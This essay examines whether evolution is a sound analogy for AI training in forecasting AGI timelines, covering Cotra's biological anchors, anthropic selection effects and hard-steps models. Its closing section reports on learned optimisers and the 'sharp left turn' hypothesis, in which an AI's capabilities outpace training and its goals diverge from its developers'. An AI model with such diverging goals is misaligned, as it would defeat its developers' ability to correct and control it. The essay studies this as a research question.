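# Evolution as a comparison for AI training: does it help or mislead forecasts of AI capabilities?

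## What is being compared with what

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, over hundreds of millions of years. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) use that history as evidence because it is the only finished example of a process that began with no intelligence and ended with a great deal of it. They want to know whether and when human-level AI will arrive, which roughly means machines that match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Their estimates of the date, called timelines, can become much longer or much shorter depending on how they draw the comparison with evolution. Both sides of the comparison have several stages, and writers match the stages up in different ways, often without saying which way they chose.

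### Selection, brains and training runs

A genome is all the DNA that an organism inherits. Copying errors change it slightly from parent to child, and sexual reproduction shuffles it. Some variants lead their carriers to leave more surviving offspring, and those variants become more common. This process involves no foresight. If one individual in a thousand carries a variant that gives its carriers one per cent more surviving offspring, then in the simplest model the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. The variant needs about 700 generations to reach half the population, or some 17,000 years for humans. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, describes the result as learned information that selection encodes in the genome. Some of this information fits only past challenges, and some is general enough to work in new conditions.

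Natural selection changes brains only indirectly, by changing the genomes that guide their growth. Each brain then learns from experience, which changes the strength of its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A child who practises sums ends up with different synapses from a child who does not. The results of this within-lifetime learning do not pass into the genome, so the next generation has to start again, though it may have teachers and books.

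An outer optimiser, such as natural selection, is a search process that shapes a system which then acts or learns by itself. An inner learner, such as a brain, is a system that came out of such a process and can itself learn.

To build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its day, engineers write a program that specifies a neural network's design and training procedure. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment, or token. A method called gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. In the next phase, reinforcement learning, they give the model tasks such as contest mathematics or programming, score its attempts, and adjust the weights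 to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. Gradient descent is the outer optimiser in both phases.

The model's weights stay fixed when people use it after training, but it can still adapt to the prompt, the text that a user supplies. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this in-context learning as learning from demonstrations in the prompt. If the prompt contains "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=", a model that answers 7 has learned to add one to the correct sum from those examples rather than from training.

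The two demonstrations fit the answer 7, but they also fit the conclusion that somebody made two mistakes and 3+3 is still 6. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one conclusion over another before it has seen the data. It may come from structure present at birth, the design of a network, or earlier training.

Forecasters measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy*, his 2025 interview with the AI researcher. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so that run took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. To place biology on the same scale, a forecaster has to decide which activity in a nerve cell counts as an operation and whose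 nerve cells to include.

### Three ways of lining them up

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to evolution, and in-context learning to what a person learns in a lifetime. He argues that evolution and gradient descent are both slow processes that compress an enormous amount of experience, into DNA and weights respectively, through small local improvements. He adds that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in an inherited trait follows the gradient of fitness, much as the change in a weight follows the gradient of the error. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) use the same pairing in a laboratory study, *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*. They liken in-context learning to the way the water flea *Daphnia* grows a protective helmet only when it detects the chemical traces of a predator. The flea's genes are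 the same with or without the helmet, just as a model's weights are the same whatever the prompt.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the genome to the code, a lifetime to training, and evolution to the work of engineers, since people have so far designed learning algorithms by hand. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level AI.) Others place pretraining somewhere between evolution and a lifetime. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, took this position in *Dario Amodei*, his conversation with Patel, and Karpathy had described pretraining in similar terms a few months earlier.

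| In biology | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime | Training as something between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | The engineers' own research | The engineers' research, and pretraining in part |
| Genome | The trained weights | The code | No exact counterpart: the code, plus some of what pretraining puts into the weights |
| Within-lifetime learning | In-context learning | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | In-context learning, and pretraining in part |
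| Adult brain | The model together with what is in its context | The trained model | The trained model together with what is in its context |
| Who draws it this way | Buckman; Ku and colleagues | Byrnes | Amodei and Karpathy, to Patel |

None of the comparisons in the columns fits exactly. If training is compared to evolution, it is unclear whether the weights correspond to a genome or a brain. Ku and colleagues match them with the genotype. Other writers treat the trained model as the brain, which leaves no counterpart for the long stage in which a genome grows a brain. Buckman acknowledges two mismatches in his own comparison. Language models have more weights than the human genome has room for, and a model at the start of a conversation can already do far more than a newborn baby.

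The time scales also differ. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) describe biological learning over seconds, hours, years and millennia, with evolution as the slowest process. For language models they find only two scales, a long pretraining and a fast period of use that doesn't change the weights. Most of the information also arrives at different stages. According to the post *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, a model starts with a few kilobytes of code, pretraining then fills in hundreds of billions of weights, and the context adds very little. In people, an enormous amount of evolution produces a fairly small genome, and a much shorter childhood supplies most of the information. The post concludes that the two are basically not analogous. That seems too strong in general, because whether a mismatch matters depends on what the forecaster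 wants to infer.

### The example of arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a small, randomly initialized network of 86 million weights to add, using 90,000 worked sums. The sums used numbers of up to three digits, and the solutions followed an Indonesian classroom method that works from left to right. The network was trained only to predict the next token, without reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on problems outside the training set stayed under 10% at first, rose to about 60% in a middle phase, and ended above 80%.

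Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied the other kind of learning by giving six already trained language models the off-by-one sums described above, without changing any weights. All six picked up the rule to some extent and improved with more examples, and the best two were almost perfect after eight. In one model, the researchers traced the extra "+1" to a handful of attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. When they replaced the output of six such heads with the output the same heads give on ordinary sums, accuracy on the off-by-one task fell from 86% to zero, and the model went back to adding correctly.

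One learner needed 90,000 examples and another needed eight. What should a forecaster expect for a new subject, such as a new branch of mathematics?

If training corresponds to evolution, the 90,000 sums correspond to the experience of a child's ancestors and shouldn't be compared with the child's exercise book. The child's counterpart is the model that needed eight examples. On this reading, developers do one very large training run, after which the model can learn new skills from a few demonstrations. A model that was better at learning in context might learn a whole subject with no further training.

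If training is compared to a lifetime, the 90,000 sums correspond to schooling, and a child needs many fewer. The forecaster concludes that the learning algorithm is worse than the brain's and that a large part of future progress depends on inventing a better one. The off-by-one result also looks much less impressive, because the model is then like an adult who can already add and works out a puzzle.

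On the view that training is something between evolution and childhood learning, a network that starts from random weights and is trained only on sums is an odd test, because it has had the equivalent of neither. The number of examples a model needs should depend on what it has already gained from pretraining. *Nothing from Something* (2026), a study of small models and the number zero, gives this some support. It found that pretraining on language can help models learn new mathematical concepts faster. It is unclear what carries over, but the study raises the possibility that it is the ordinary word "nothing". A forecaster who holds this view expects models to need fewer examples for each new subject as pretraining grows broader, but cannot use either evolution or childhood to estimate how many.

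None of these experiments refutes any of the three readings. The mapping determines which human quantity should be compared with the 90,000, and the forecast follows from that choice.

### What forecasters infer

Forecasters have used evolution to argue that human-level AI is possible and to predict how much computation it will take, how suddenly it will come, and which abilities will come first. Evolution may be a good guide to some of these and not others. A comparison supports a conclusion only where the two things share the features that conclusion depends on.

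Biologists expect flexible traits, like the water flea's helmet, where conditions change often and reliable cues exist, and fixed traits where conditions are stable. Ku and colleagues tested this rule on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, by training them on tasks whose stability and cues could be varied. The rule mostly held. The models relied on the prompt when the task kept changing and the prompt's examples were reliable, and came to rely on their weights when the task stayed the same. But in an image-labelling task with perfectly reliable prompts, they kept using the prompt even though the task never changed. Flexibility is a burden to an animal, so selection tends to remove it once it is useless. It may be almost no burden to a transformer, or, as the researchers also suggest, relying on weights may have been too hard to learn in this task. The biological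 rule correctly predicted the effect of useful information, but failed where it depended on a burden that animals bear.

The claim that human-level AI is possible depends least on how evolution is matched to AI training. Natural selection produced general intelligence from ordinary matter without a plan, so some physical process can do it. This holds whether gradient descent is more like natural selection or more like learning during childhood. The serious worry is that only places where intelligence evolved contain anyone to notice it.

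Estimates of how much compute training will need, however, depend almost entirely on the mapping. If training corresponds to evolution, the forecaster adds up the operations of all the nervous systems that existed over the course of evolution. If it corresponds to a lifetime, the forecaster counts only the operations of one brain from birth to adulthood. These totals differ by many powers of ten, so placing training somewhere between them gives a range that hardly constrains a timeline. Even a correct mapping could give the wrong estimate. Buckman holds that gradient descent is the counterpart of evolution, but he also thinks it is vastly more efficient, because it calculates the direction of improvement, while selection has to find it through the births and deaths of animals. A forecaster can therefore accept his whole analogy and still reject evolution's total as an estimate of the compute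 training needs.

People can also easily switch mappings partway through an argument. For example, someone might excuse the large amount of data a model needs because training is like evolution, then estimate the computation needed for human-level AI from what a brain performs in a single childhood. This argument uses two columns of the table, which may be defensible but needs to be justified.

The evolutionary argument for a sudden jump in AI capabilities is that evolution built the human brain slowly, and people then built a civilisation in a tiny fraction of that time. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes and rejects the corresponding forecast for AI, in which gradient descent produces something inside the model that gains abilities much faster than gradient descent can add them. This inner learner would have to be distinct from the outer optimiser, faster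 than it, and able to build on what it has learned. If training is compared with evolution, the inner learner could be in-context learning, though what a model learns from a prompt is lost when the prompt is gone unless somebody stores it. If training is compared with a human lifetime, the fast learner is the training run itself, which developers have been watching all along, and not a separate learner inside the model.

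Under any of the mappings, biology helps least in predicting the order in which abilities appear. Animals could see and move long before any of them spoke, whereas language models begin with text. The order also differs within mathematics. Lumbantobing and Situngkir's small network learned the procedure for a long sum while it was still getting the small sums inside it wrong, although schools usually teach the small sums first. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked frontier models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer for every model except one that could run code, and most models made some errors at 20 digits. Language models from Google and OpenAI had by then won medals in international mathematics competitions, whereas people learn to add reliably before they reach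 that level. Later models may do better. Some of the errors had a non-biological cause. GPT-5 added more accurately when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, apparently because its software cuts long numbers into groups of three digits before the network receives them.

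## The view that evolution's success limits how hard human-level AI can be

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that animal and human intelligence should encourage the builders of thinking machines, just as birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument as two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means. The second is that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. The conclusion follows from the premises, and hardly anyone in this debate disputes the first, so the dispute is about the second.

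On this view, evolution's success limits how hard it can be to build human-level AI. If a process as blind and slow as natural selection could produce human intelligence, then engineers should need less time and effort, because they can plan, copy one another and drop bad ideas early.

### What the argument needs

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) break Chalmers's second premise into smaller claims and find two different arguments in it. Both rest on the claim that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. In the easy case they describe, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life eventually produce beings like humans.

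According to what Shulman and Bostrom call the argument from problem difficulty, anything evolution found without extraordinary luck cannot be extremely difficult for engineers, so they will manage it before too long. This version leaves open which method engineers would use. Its weak point is the inference from what evolution did to what engineers can do. Shulman and Bostrom note that confidence in engineers needs support from outside the history of life. They add that a forecaster with enough of that confidence doesn't need the evolutionary argument, since they would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution had not. The argument is therefore most useful to forecasters with moderate views, who think engineers are at least not much worse than evolution at solving problems.

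Their other, more specific version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, is that engineers could copy the process itself by creating a population of programs, testing them, keeping the best, varying those and repeating. The extra premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat natural selection's search on a human timescale. Shulman and Bostrom tried to calculate how much computation that would take.

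Shulman and Bostrom started from about 10^19 living insects, each with the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons. They multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. A realistic electrical model needs 1.2 million, and more detailed ones need up to 10,000 times more than that. Models that lump neurons together need 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the required speed by a billion. Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, sustained for a year.

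The top of that range follows from their inputs, but the bottom does not, because 10^25 neurons at one operation per second each, sped up a billion times, come to 10^34 operations per second. The difference matters a little, because they also say that ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would take the fastest supercomputer of the day from 10^16 to 10^31, the bottom of their range, but not to 10^34. Either way, they conclude that a straightforward rerun of evolution is far out of reach and that this version of the argument depends on how much of evolution's work engineers can skip.

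### Deriving the biological anchors

Eight years later Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, repeated the exercise with different animals and for a different purpose. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would match that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used several quantities from biology as guides. The largest, the evolution anchor, is the computation that all nervous systems have done since the first ones evolved.

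The calculation has three inputs. For elapsed time, Cotra uses the roughly 600 million years since animals split from other complex life, which is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, rounded to 10^16. For the number of animals, she uses nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any moment, and she settles on 10^21. For the computation per nervous system, she notes that the laboratory worm *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses and assumes 10,000 FLOP per second. Together, the worms therefore perform 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. That is about 17 quadrillion times the computation used to train Llama 3.

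The 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP, without a derivation. Cotra's report puts it at 10^41, as does *Biological Anchors*, the long explanation of her report that Scott Alexander published on the same blog some years earlier. Elsewhere in the literature, 10^45 is the result of a separate calculation from sunlight, described below. Using it as Cotra's estimate overstates her figure for evolution's computation by a factor of ten thousand.

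The lifetime anchor is much smaller. Cotra assumes that a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and that people take about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach their most productive age. The product is 10^24 FLOP, less than Meta used to train Llama 3. She expected training to require more compute than this, and raised her median estimate by a factor of a thousand. Existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, had trained for the equivalent of 10,000. Babies may also start with useful expectations about faces, objects or language, which a model needs compute to learn.

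Cotra then made a further correction on economic grounds. If a few million dollars' worth of computation were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have done so by 2020. She therefore ruled out training requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and pushed its median to about 10^28 FLOP. The correction is one reason she gave that anchor a weight of only 5%.

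Her genome anchor starts from the size of the human genome, about 750 megabytes. She treats each byte as one adjustable weight and supposes that this compact description could expand into a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her figure for the brain. Because selection depends on how well an animal survives and breeds over years, she assumes each training example lasts about five years on average. Her median estimate for training is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, or roughly two billion five-year trials. She gave this anchor a weight of 10%. One reason for her doubt is that mice have about as much DNA as people but much smaller brains, so by the same reasoning, a model with a mouse's ability to pick up new skills should have cost about $2 million to train. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn a complex new game within minutes.

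Her remaining three anchors, which get most of the weight in her forecast, combine a brain-sized neural network with the ratios of computation, parameters and data that engineers had measured in existing networks. They differ in the horizon, which is how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback.

| What Cotra anchors on | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human life, after adjustments | 10^28 | 5% |
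| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| The genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

She used evolution more as an upper limit than as an estimate. She thought it only 10% likely that training would take about as much computation as evolution did, but 90% likely that this amount or less would be enough. Her best argument for the limit is AlphaStar, whose training used less computation than nervous systems performed in one second of evolution. If gradient descent were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals.

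### Is 10^41 too high or too low?

Nematodes account for most of the total. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second add up to 7 × 10^24, close to the nematodes' 10^25, but there have only been billions of people for about two centuries. Shulman and Bostrom put the population before farming at under ten million, which would reduce the human figure to about a thousandth of the nematodes'. The anchor therefore depends mostly on estimates of how many nematodes there are and how much computation each one performs. Varying the number of nematodes across Cotra's range changes the result by a factor of a hundred.

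It is also hard to say how much nematodes contributed to the evolution of human intelligence. Today's nematodes are not our ancestors, and most of what selection did to them is irrelevant to building a mind. Leaving out side branches like theirs would reduce the estimate of evolution's total computation, and so lower the upper limit on what human-level AI would require. Cotra includes them because she is estimating how much computation evolution used as a whole, and nobody knows how much of that computation was necessary.

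Other critics think Cotra left out the environment in which animals evolved, which programmers would have to simulate. Sempere (2022) raised this objection in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt try to measure its effect and that of several related objections. Their paper is an unpolished draft from a two-month mentorship project in 2023, but it is useful because it puts numbers on objections that people usually leave vague.

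To estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment, they use two examples from Sempere. The hardware that runs the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and a detailed simulation of the Earth's atmosphere uses about 4 × 10^13. Running either for the whole of evolution would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP. This is negligible next to 10^41, so on these figures the objection fails, but only because all the animals share one world. If each of the 10^21 worms needed its own Minecraft, the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

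A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose thought the simulated world would need to be far more detailed, down to the molecule. His estimate starts with 10^10 people of 10^28 atoms each and multiplies by a million to allow for other creatures and their surroundings. At one FLOP per atom per second over the course of evolution, the total is 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think that one FLOP per atom is much too low and that the factor of a million is arbitrary. That total would put a rerun of evolution permanently out of reach. Shulman and Bostrom had already given the best reply: the ideal environment for developing intelligence is unlikely to be an exact copy of nature. Programmers could use simple games and puzzles that reward reasoning and get gradually harder.

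Ege Erdil, a forecaster, avoided the question of detail by starting from energy. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year from the sun. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit, and at the temperature of deep space the sunlight is enough for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then lowered this figure by two or three powers of ten because a FLOP takes many erasures, four or five because real systems work nowhere near the limit, two or three because most sunlight did not contribute to evolution, and two because the Earth is about a hundred times warmer than deep space. That leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The retrospective's number probably came from this estimate.

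Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency that living things achieve. They got 6 × 10^40 FLOP from the energy consumption of the human brain and 2 × 10^40 from that of the whole body, both slightly below Cotra's figure. The near agreement between two such different methods is mildly reassuring. But three of Erdil's deductions each have a range of a factor of ten, so the energy method is uncertain by a factor of a thousand even if its logic is sound. It is also a poor guide to what a simulation would require, because a computer may need more energy to imitate a process than the process itself used.

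The corrections so far mostly point to longer timelines, but the waste in natural selection points to shorter ones, and its effect may be larger than all of them except the molecular simulation. Selection isn't directed at intelligence. Brains use a lot of energy and mature slowly, and where animals die young, learning better hardly helps them. Much of the selection that occurred was in arms races between parasites and immune systems. The same lethal mutations recur because there is no record of which ones have failed. Cotra adds that populations grow as large as the food supply allows, which is probably far larger than the search required, and that luck often decides which animals survive. A designer could use smaller populations and a test less affected by luck.

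Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Savings of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's total to 10^16 FLOP, which is ten seconds of one human brain's computation. Nobody believes that figure, but there is no known way to tell where in the range the true savings lie. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary search is inefficient. Cotra agreed that engineers could do better than selection but left her median at 10^41 FLOP. She described this as a fudge to make up for computation she hadn't counted, such as that needed to evolve the cells that came before neurons.

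### One planet in a billion

Evolution's success on Earth cannot show how likely it was to produce intelligence, because intelligent observers can only find themselves on planets where it succeeded. Suppose that life arises on a trillion planets. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing intelligence, about a thousand will have intelligent inhabitants. If the chance is one in two, about 500 billion will. In both cases, all of the inhabitants will see that evolution succeeded on their own planet, so they cannot use that fact to work out which chance is the true one.

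This observation selection effect casts doubt on the claim that intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce. In the unlucky universe, a programmer would have to rerun the Earth's history about a billion times for each run that produced people, which would raise the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^50 FLOP. Evolution's success would still limit how hard human-level AI could be, but the limit would be too high to be useful.

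Philosophers disagree about whether someone who finds themselves alive should consider the two universes equally credible. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers of their kind. Every observer in either universe sees that evolution succeeded, so this observation doesn't favor either universe. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that a hypothesis becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers like oneself that it predicts. Under both assumptions together, someone who initially thought the two universes equally likely should now think the easy one 500 million times as likely as the hard one.

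A forecaster who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption can therefore stop worrying that evolution got lucky, as Shulman and Bostrom note. But they also see why many people reject the assumption. It yields near-certainty about biology from almost no biological evidence, and anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance that infinitely many observers like themselves exist must become certain of it. So they also ask what the history of life shows without the assumption.

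### Crows, octopuses and locks

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find every necessary step in their own ancestry, but not that they will find the same steps anywhere else. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation, which wasn't needed for humans to evolve. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. After learning that bats echolocate, we should think the second possibility a hundred times as likely as the first.

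They apply the same reasoning to clever animals. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless developed large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The human line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, are another example. Evolution went from simple nervous systems to flexible learning several times, so that step was probably not very hard. This favours shorter AI timelines, at least for anyone who thinks that brain design is also the difficult part of AI.

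The evidence is weaker for the earliest and latest steps towards human-level intelligence. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and may also have inherited some less visible lucky trait. Eyes evolved in many lineages, for instance, but they all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins. And no second species has reached the human level. A crow's intelligence may depend on methods that don't scale up, just as a chess program can beat every human player and be no use for anything else. Shulman and Bostrom answer that the absence of a second species proves little, since the first species to reach that level tends to occupy the niche and drive its rivals to extinction, as people did with the other hominids.

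Timing is another kind of evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in the 1980s that intelligence took a large part of the Earth's habitable period to appear. The time intelligence typically takes to evolve has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the two were about equal. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, we should have expected to appear much earlier. Carter concluded that it probably takes far longer, which means that most planets like ours run out of time before intelligence evolves and that we were lucky.

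His model has a more encouraging side, which the economist Robin Hanson explains with an example about picking locks. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The easiest takes a hundredth of an hour on average and the hardest a hundred hours, and we hear only about the people who open all five in time. For them, the easy locks take about as long as usual. The hard locks all take about the same time as each other, whether the average is one hour or a million years, because anyone who took longer ran out of time and we don't hear about them. The time left at the end is also about as long as the time spent on a hard lock.

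The Earth's remaining habitable time therefore gives a clue to the number of hard steps, those that would usually take longer than the whole habitable period. Suppose n hard steps must happen in order, each with a small, constant chance per year. The chance of finishing by time t is then roughly proportional to t^n. Among planets that finish before their habitable period ends at time T, the share that finish by t is (t/T)^n. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left, so t/T is about 0.8. With three hard steps, about half of all successful planets would finish as early as ours did. With seven, the figure Hanson used, the share is 21%. With twenty it is about 1%, and with a hundred it is practically zero.

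So the model allows for a few hard steps that required luck, but not for luck at every stage. It also limits when those steps could have happened. The last of seven hard steps might have been the appearance of human intelligence itself, but the chance that any of the other six also happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is below 1%. If the part of the brain's design that AI still lacks evolved in that period, engineers probably don't have to reproduce a whole series of improbable steps.

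The model depends on its assumptions, but Shulman and Bostrom show that changing some of them strengthens the conclusion. For example, if complex life had to wait hundreds of millions of years for oxygen, there is even less room for hard steps. They also describe a case that the model can't detect, in which a poor nervous system design usually arises first, spreads across the planet and blocks every better one. Evolution would then stall early on most planets, and the few exceptions would have a history like ours.

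Erdil tried to use all this to correct the evolution anchor. He combined Hanson's later work on how rarely civilisations arise with the point that many short searches in parallel are worth much less than one long one. He concluded that luck adds at most six orders of magnitude to the estimate, giving a range of 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. He also saw a case for adding nothing. If hard steps are evenly spaced, the last one should have occurred about 300 million years ago. If everything that matters for general intelligence appeared in the past ten million years, then none of it was a hard step. Ahuja and Schmidt caution that these numbers depend heavily on Hanson's model.

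### A ceiling on the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI for more than two decades, rejects the whole method. He argues that evolution and engineers use computation in different ways, so a total for one is no guide to the other. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and a brain makes up for this by running billions of them at once. A chip can perform billions of steps one after another, which lets it do some tasks with far less computation. The computation an AI requires also depends on how much its builders understand, and nobody knows how the two are related. He expects new ideas to change the amount required before the old methods become practical. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* essay illustrates the objection with an imagined Victorian scientist who knows that the moon travels through space and so predicts spaceships for the year in which ocean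 liners will be as big as the moon.

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, replies that this mistakes the purpose of the exercise. He ran Open Philanthropy when it commissioned Cotra's report, and he accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of it. But an expensive method that works still sets a latest date for human-level AI, because by the time somebody can afford it, somebody will have used either that method or a cheaper one. If Yudkowsky is right about new ideas, human-level AI will arrive before that date, which will still be correct as a limit. Similarly, if a ship the size of the moon could fly, the Victorian's forecast would give a valid latest date for the first spaceship, though it would be useless for predicting the actual date.

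Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree mainly about that last condition. A method that doesn't work sets no limit, however much compute it is given, and Yudkowsky doubted that the networks of 2020 would reach human level at any size. Karnofsky thought that something close to them probably could, given decades of further work. The evolution anchor has an advantage over the anchors based on neural networks, because the process behind it has worked at least once. But that advantage applies only to a real rerun of evolution, with a suitable world to evolve in and whatever luck the Earth had. The total of 10^41 FLOP accounts for neither. The lifetime anchor also describes a process that worked, but only for a brain that evolution had already shaped.

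This limit is secure, but the date it gives is very late. Alexander, in his account of Cotra's report, estimates that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that the cost of computation was halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, a run of 10^41 FLOP would have cost 10^24 dollars in 2020 and would cost 100 billion dollars after about 108 years. If better algorithms also halved the computation needed every two and a half years, it would take 54 years, until the mid-2070s. Evolution's total can therefore be used to argue against the view that human-level AI is centuries away or impossible, but not to choose between forecasts of 2030 and 2060. Any tighter limit has to come from the anchors that require less computation, and those depend on claims about neural networks rather than about evolution.

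The same number can therefore make a forecast earlier or later. Used as an upper limit, it should shorten the timelines of anyone who had not assumed a limit. In Cotra's weighted average, it lengthens timelines because it is the largest entry. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that sceptics can get later dates by giving it more weight. Its effect on her median, 2052, is small. According to the retrospective, the estimates barely change if one drops every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

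## The view that training could produce a learner that outruns it

Evolution's total computation limits how late human-level AI could arrive. Some forecasters draw a different lesson from the same history, that capabilities can advance suddenly. Animals had nervous systems for some 600 million years before anyone planted a crop. If that period lasted one year, farming would begin about ten minutes before midnight on the last day, and people would land on the Moon with three seconds left.

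Human genes changed only a little during those ten minutes, and most of the other change came from people's learning. Forecasters who expect a jump in AI think a network's own learning could likewise start adding abilities much faster than gradient descent can.

### An optimiser inside an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes the two levels in general terms. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. The networks it produces usually aren't optimisers, but one could be, for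 example if it learned to predict the results of several plans and pick the best. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this view with natural selection and the brain. Plants, like most organisms, only carry out rules that selection has already tested. People also plan, so they can do things that selection never tested, such as building computers. Hubinger and colleagues treat the comparison only as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof of possibility, and they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

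Two levels of optimisation don't by themselves imply a jump in capabilities, because a network can outrun its training only if it also learns during use and retains what it learns. A network that plans by a fixed procedure is a mesa-optimiser, but it will plan no better after a year of use, just as a chess program can search millions of positions without learning anything new about chess.

### The sharp left turn

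Soares (2022) named the predicted jump in *A central AI alignment problem*. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He expects some team to eventually train an AI that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology, fields far outside its training. It would probably need no practice at its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

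Soares expects the gain to be broad because many training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, much as counting apples and counting coins teach the same arithmetic. A system that learns these lessons well enough improves even in fields it has never practised. He thinks this is also how natural selection produced general intelligence without understanding or foresight. He doesn't assume that the AI will redesign itself, since people cannot redesign their own brains and still became far more capable than other animals.

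The sharp left turn is also a prediction about alignment, meaning whether an AI does what its developers intend. Soares expects alignment to fail when capabilities jump, because contact with reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but nothing similar corrects goals that differ from its developers' goals. A forecaster could accept the jump in capabilities without accepting this prediction about alignment.

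Some people tell Soares that no AI will get far ahead of the rest, because a rival will always have one that is only slightly weaker. He answers that life on Earth is the only example available, and that its record changes sharply when humans appear, on simple measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. He lists the usual replies without arguing against them: selection was not a clever optimiser, humans may not have been far above the trend, and the real cause was culture, which AI cannot gain a second time.

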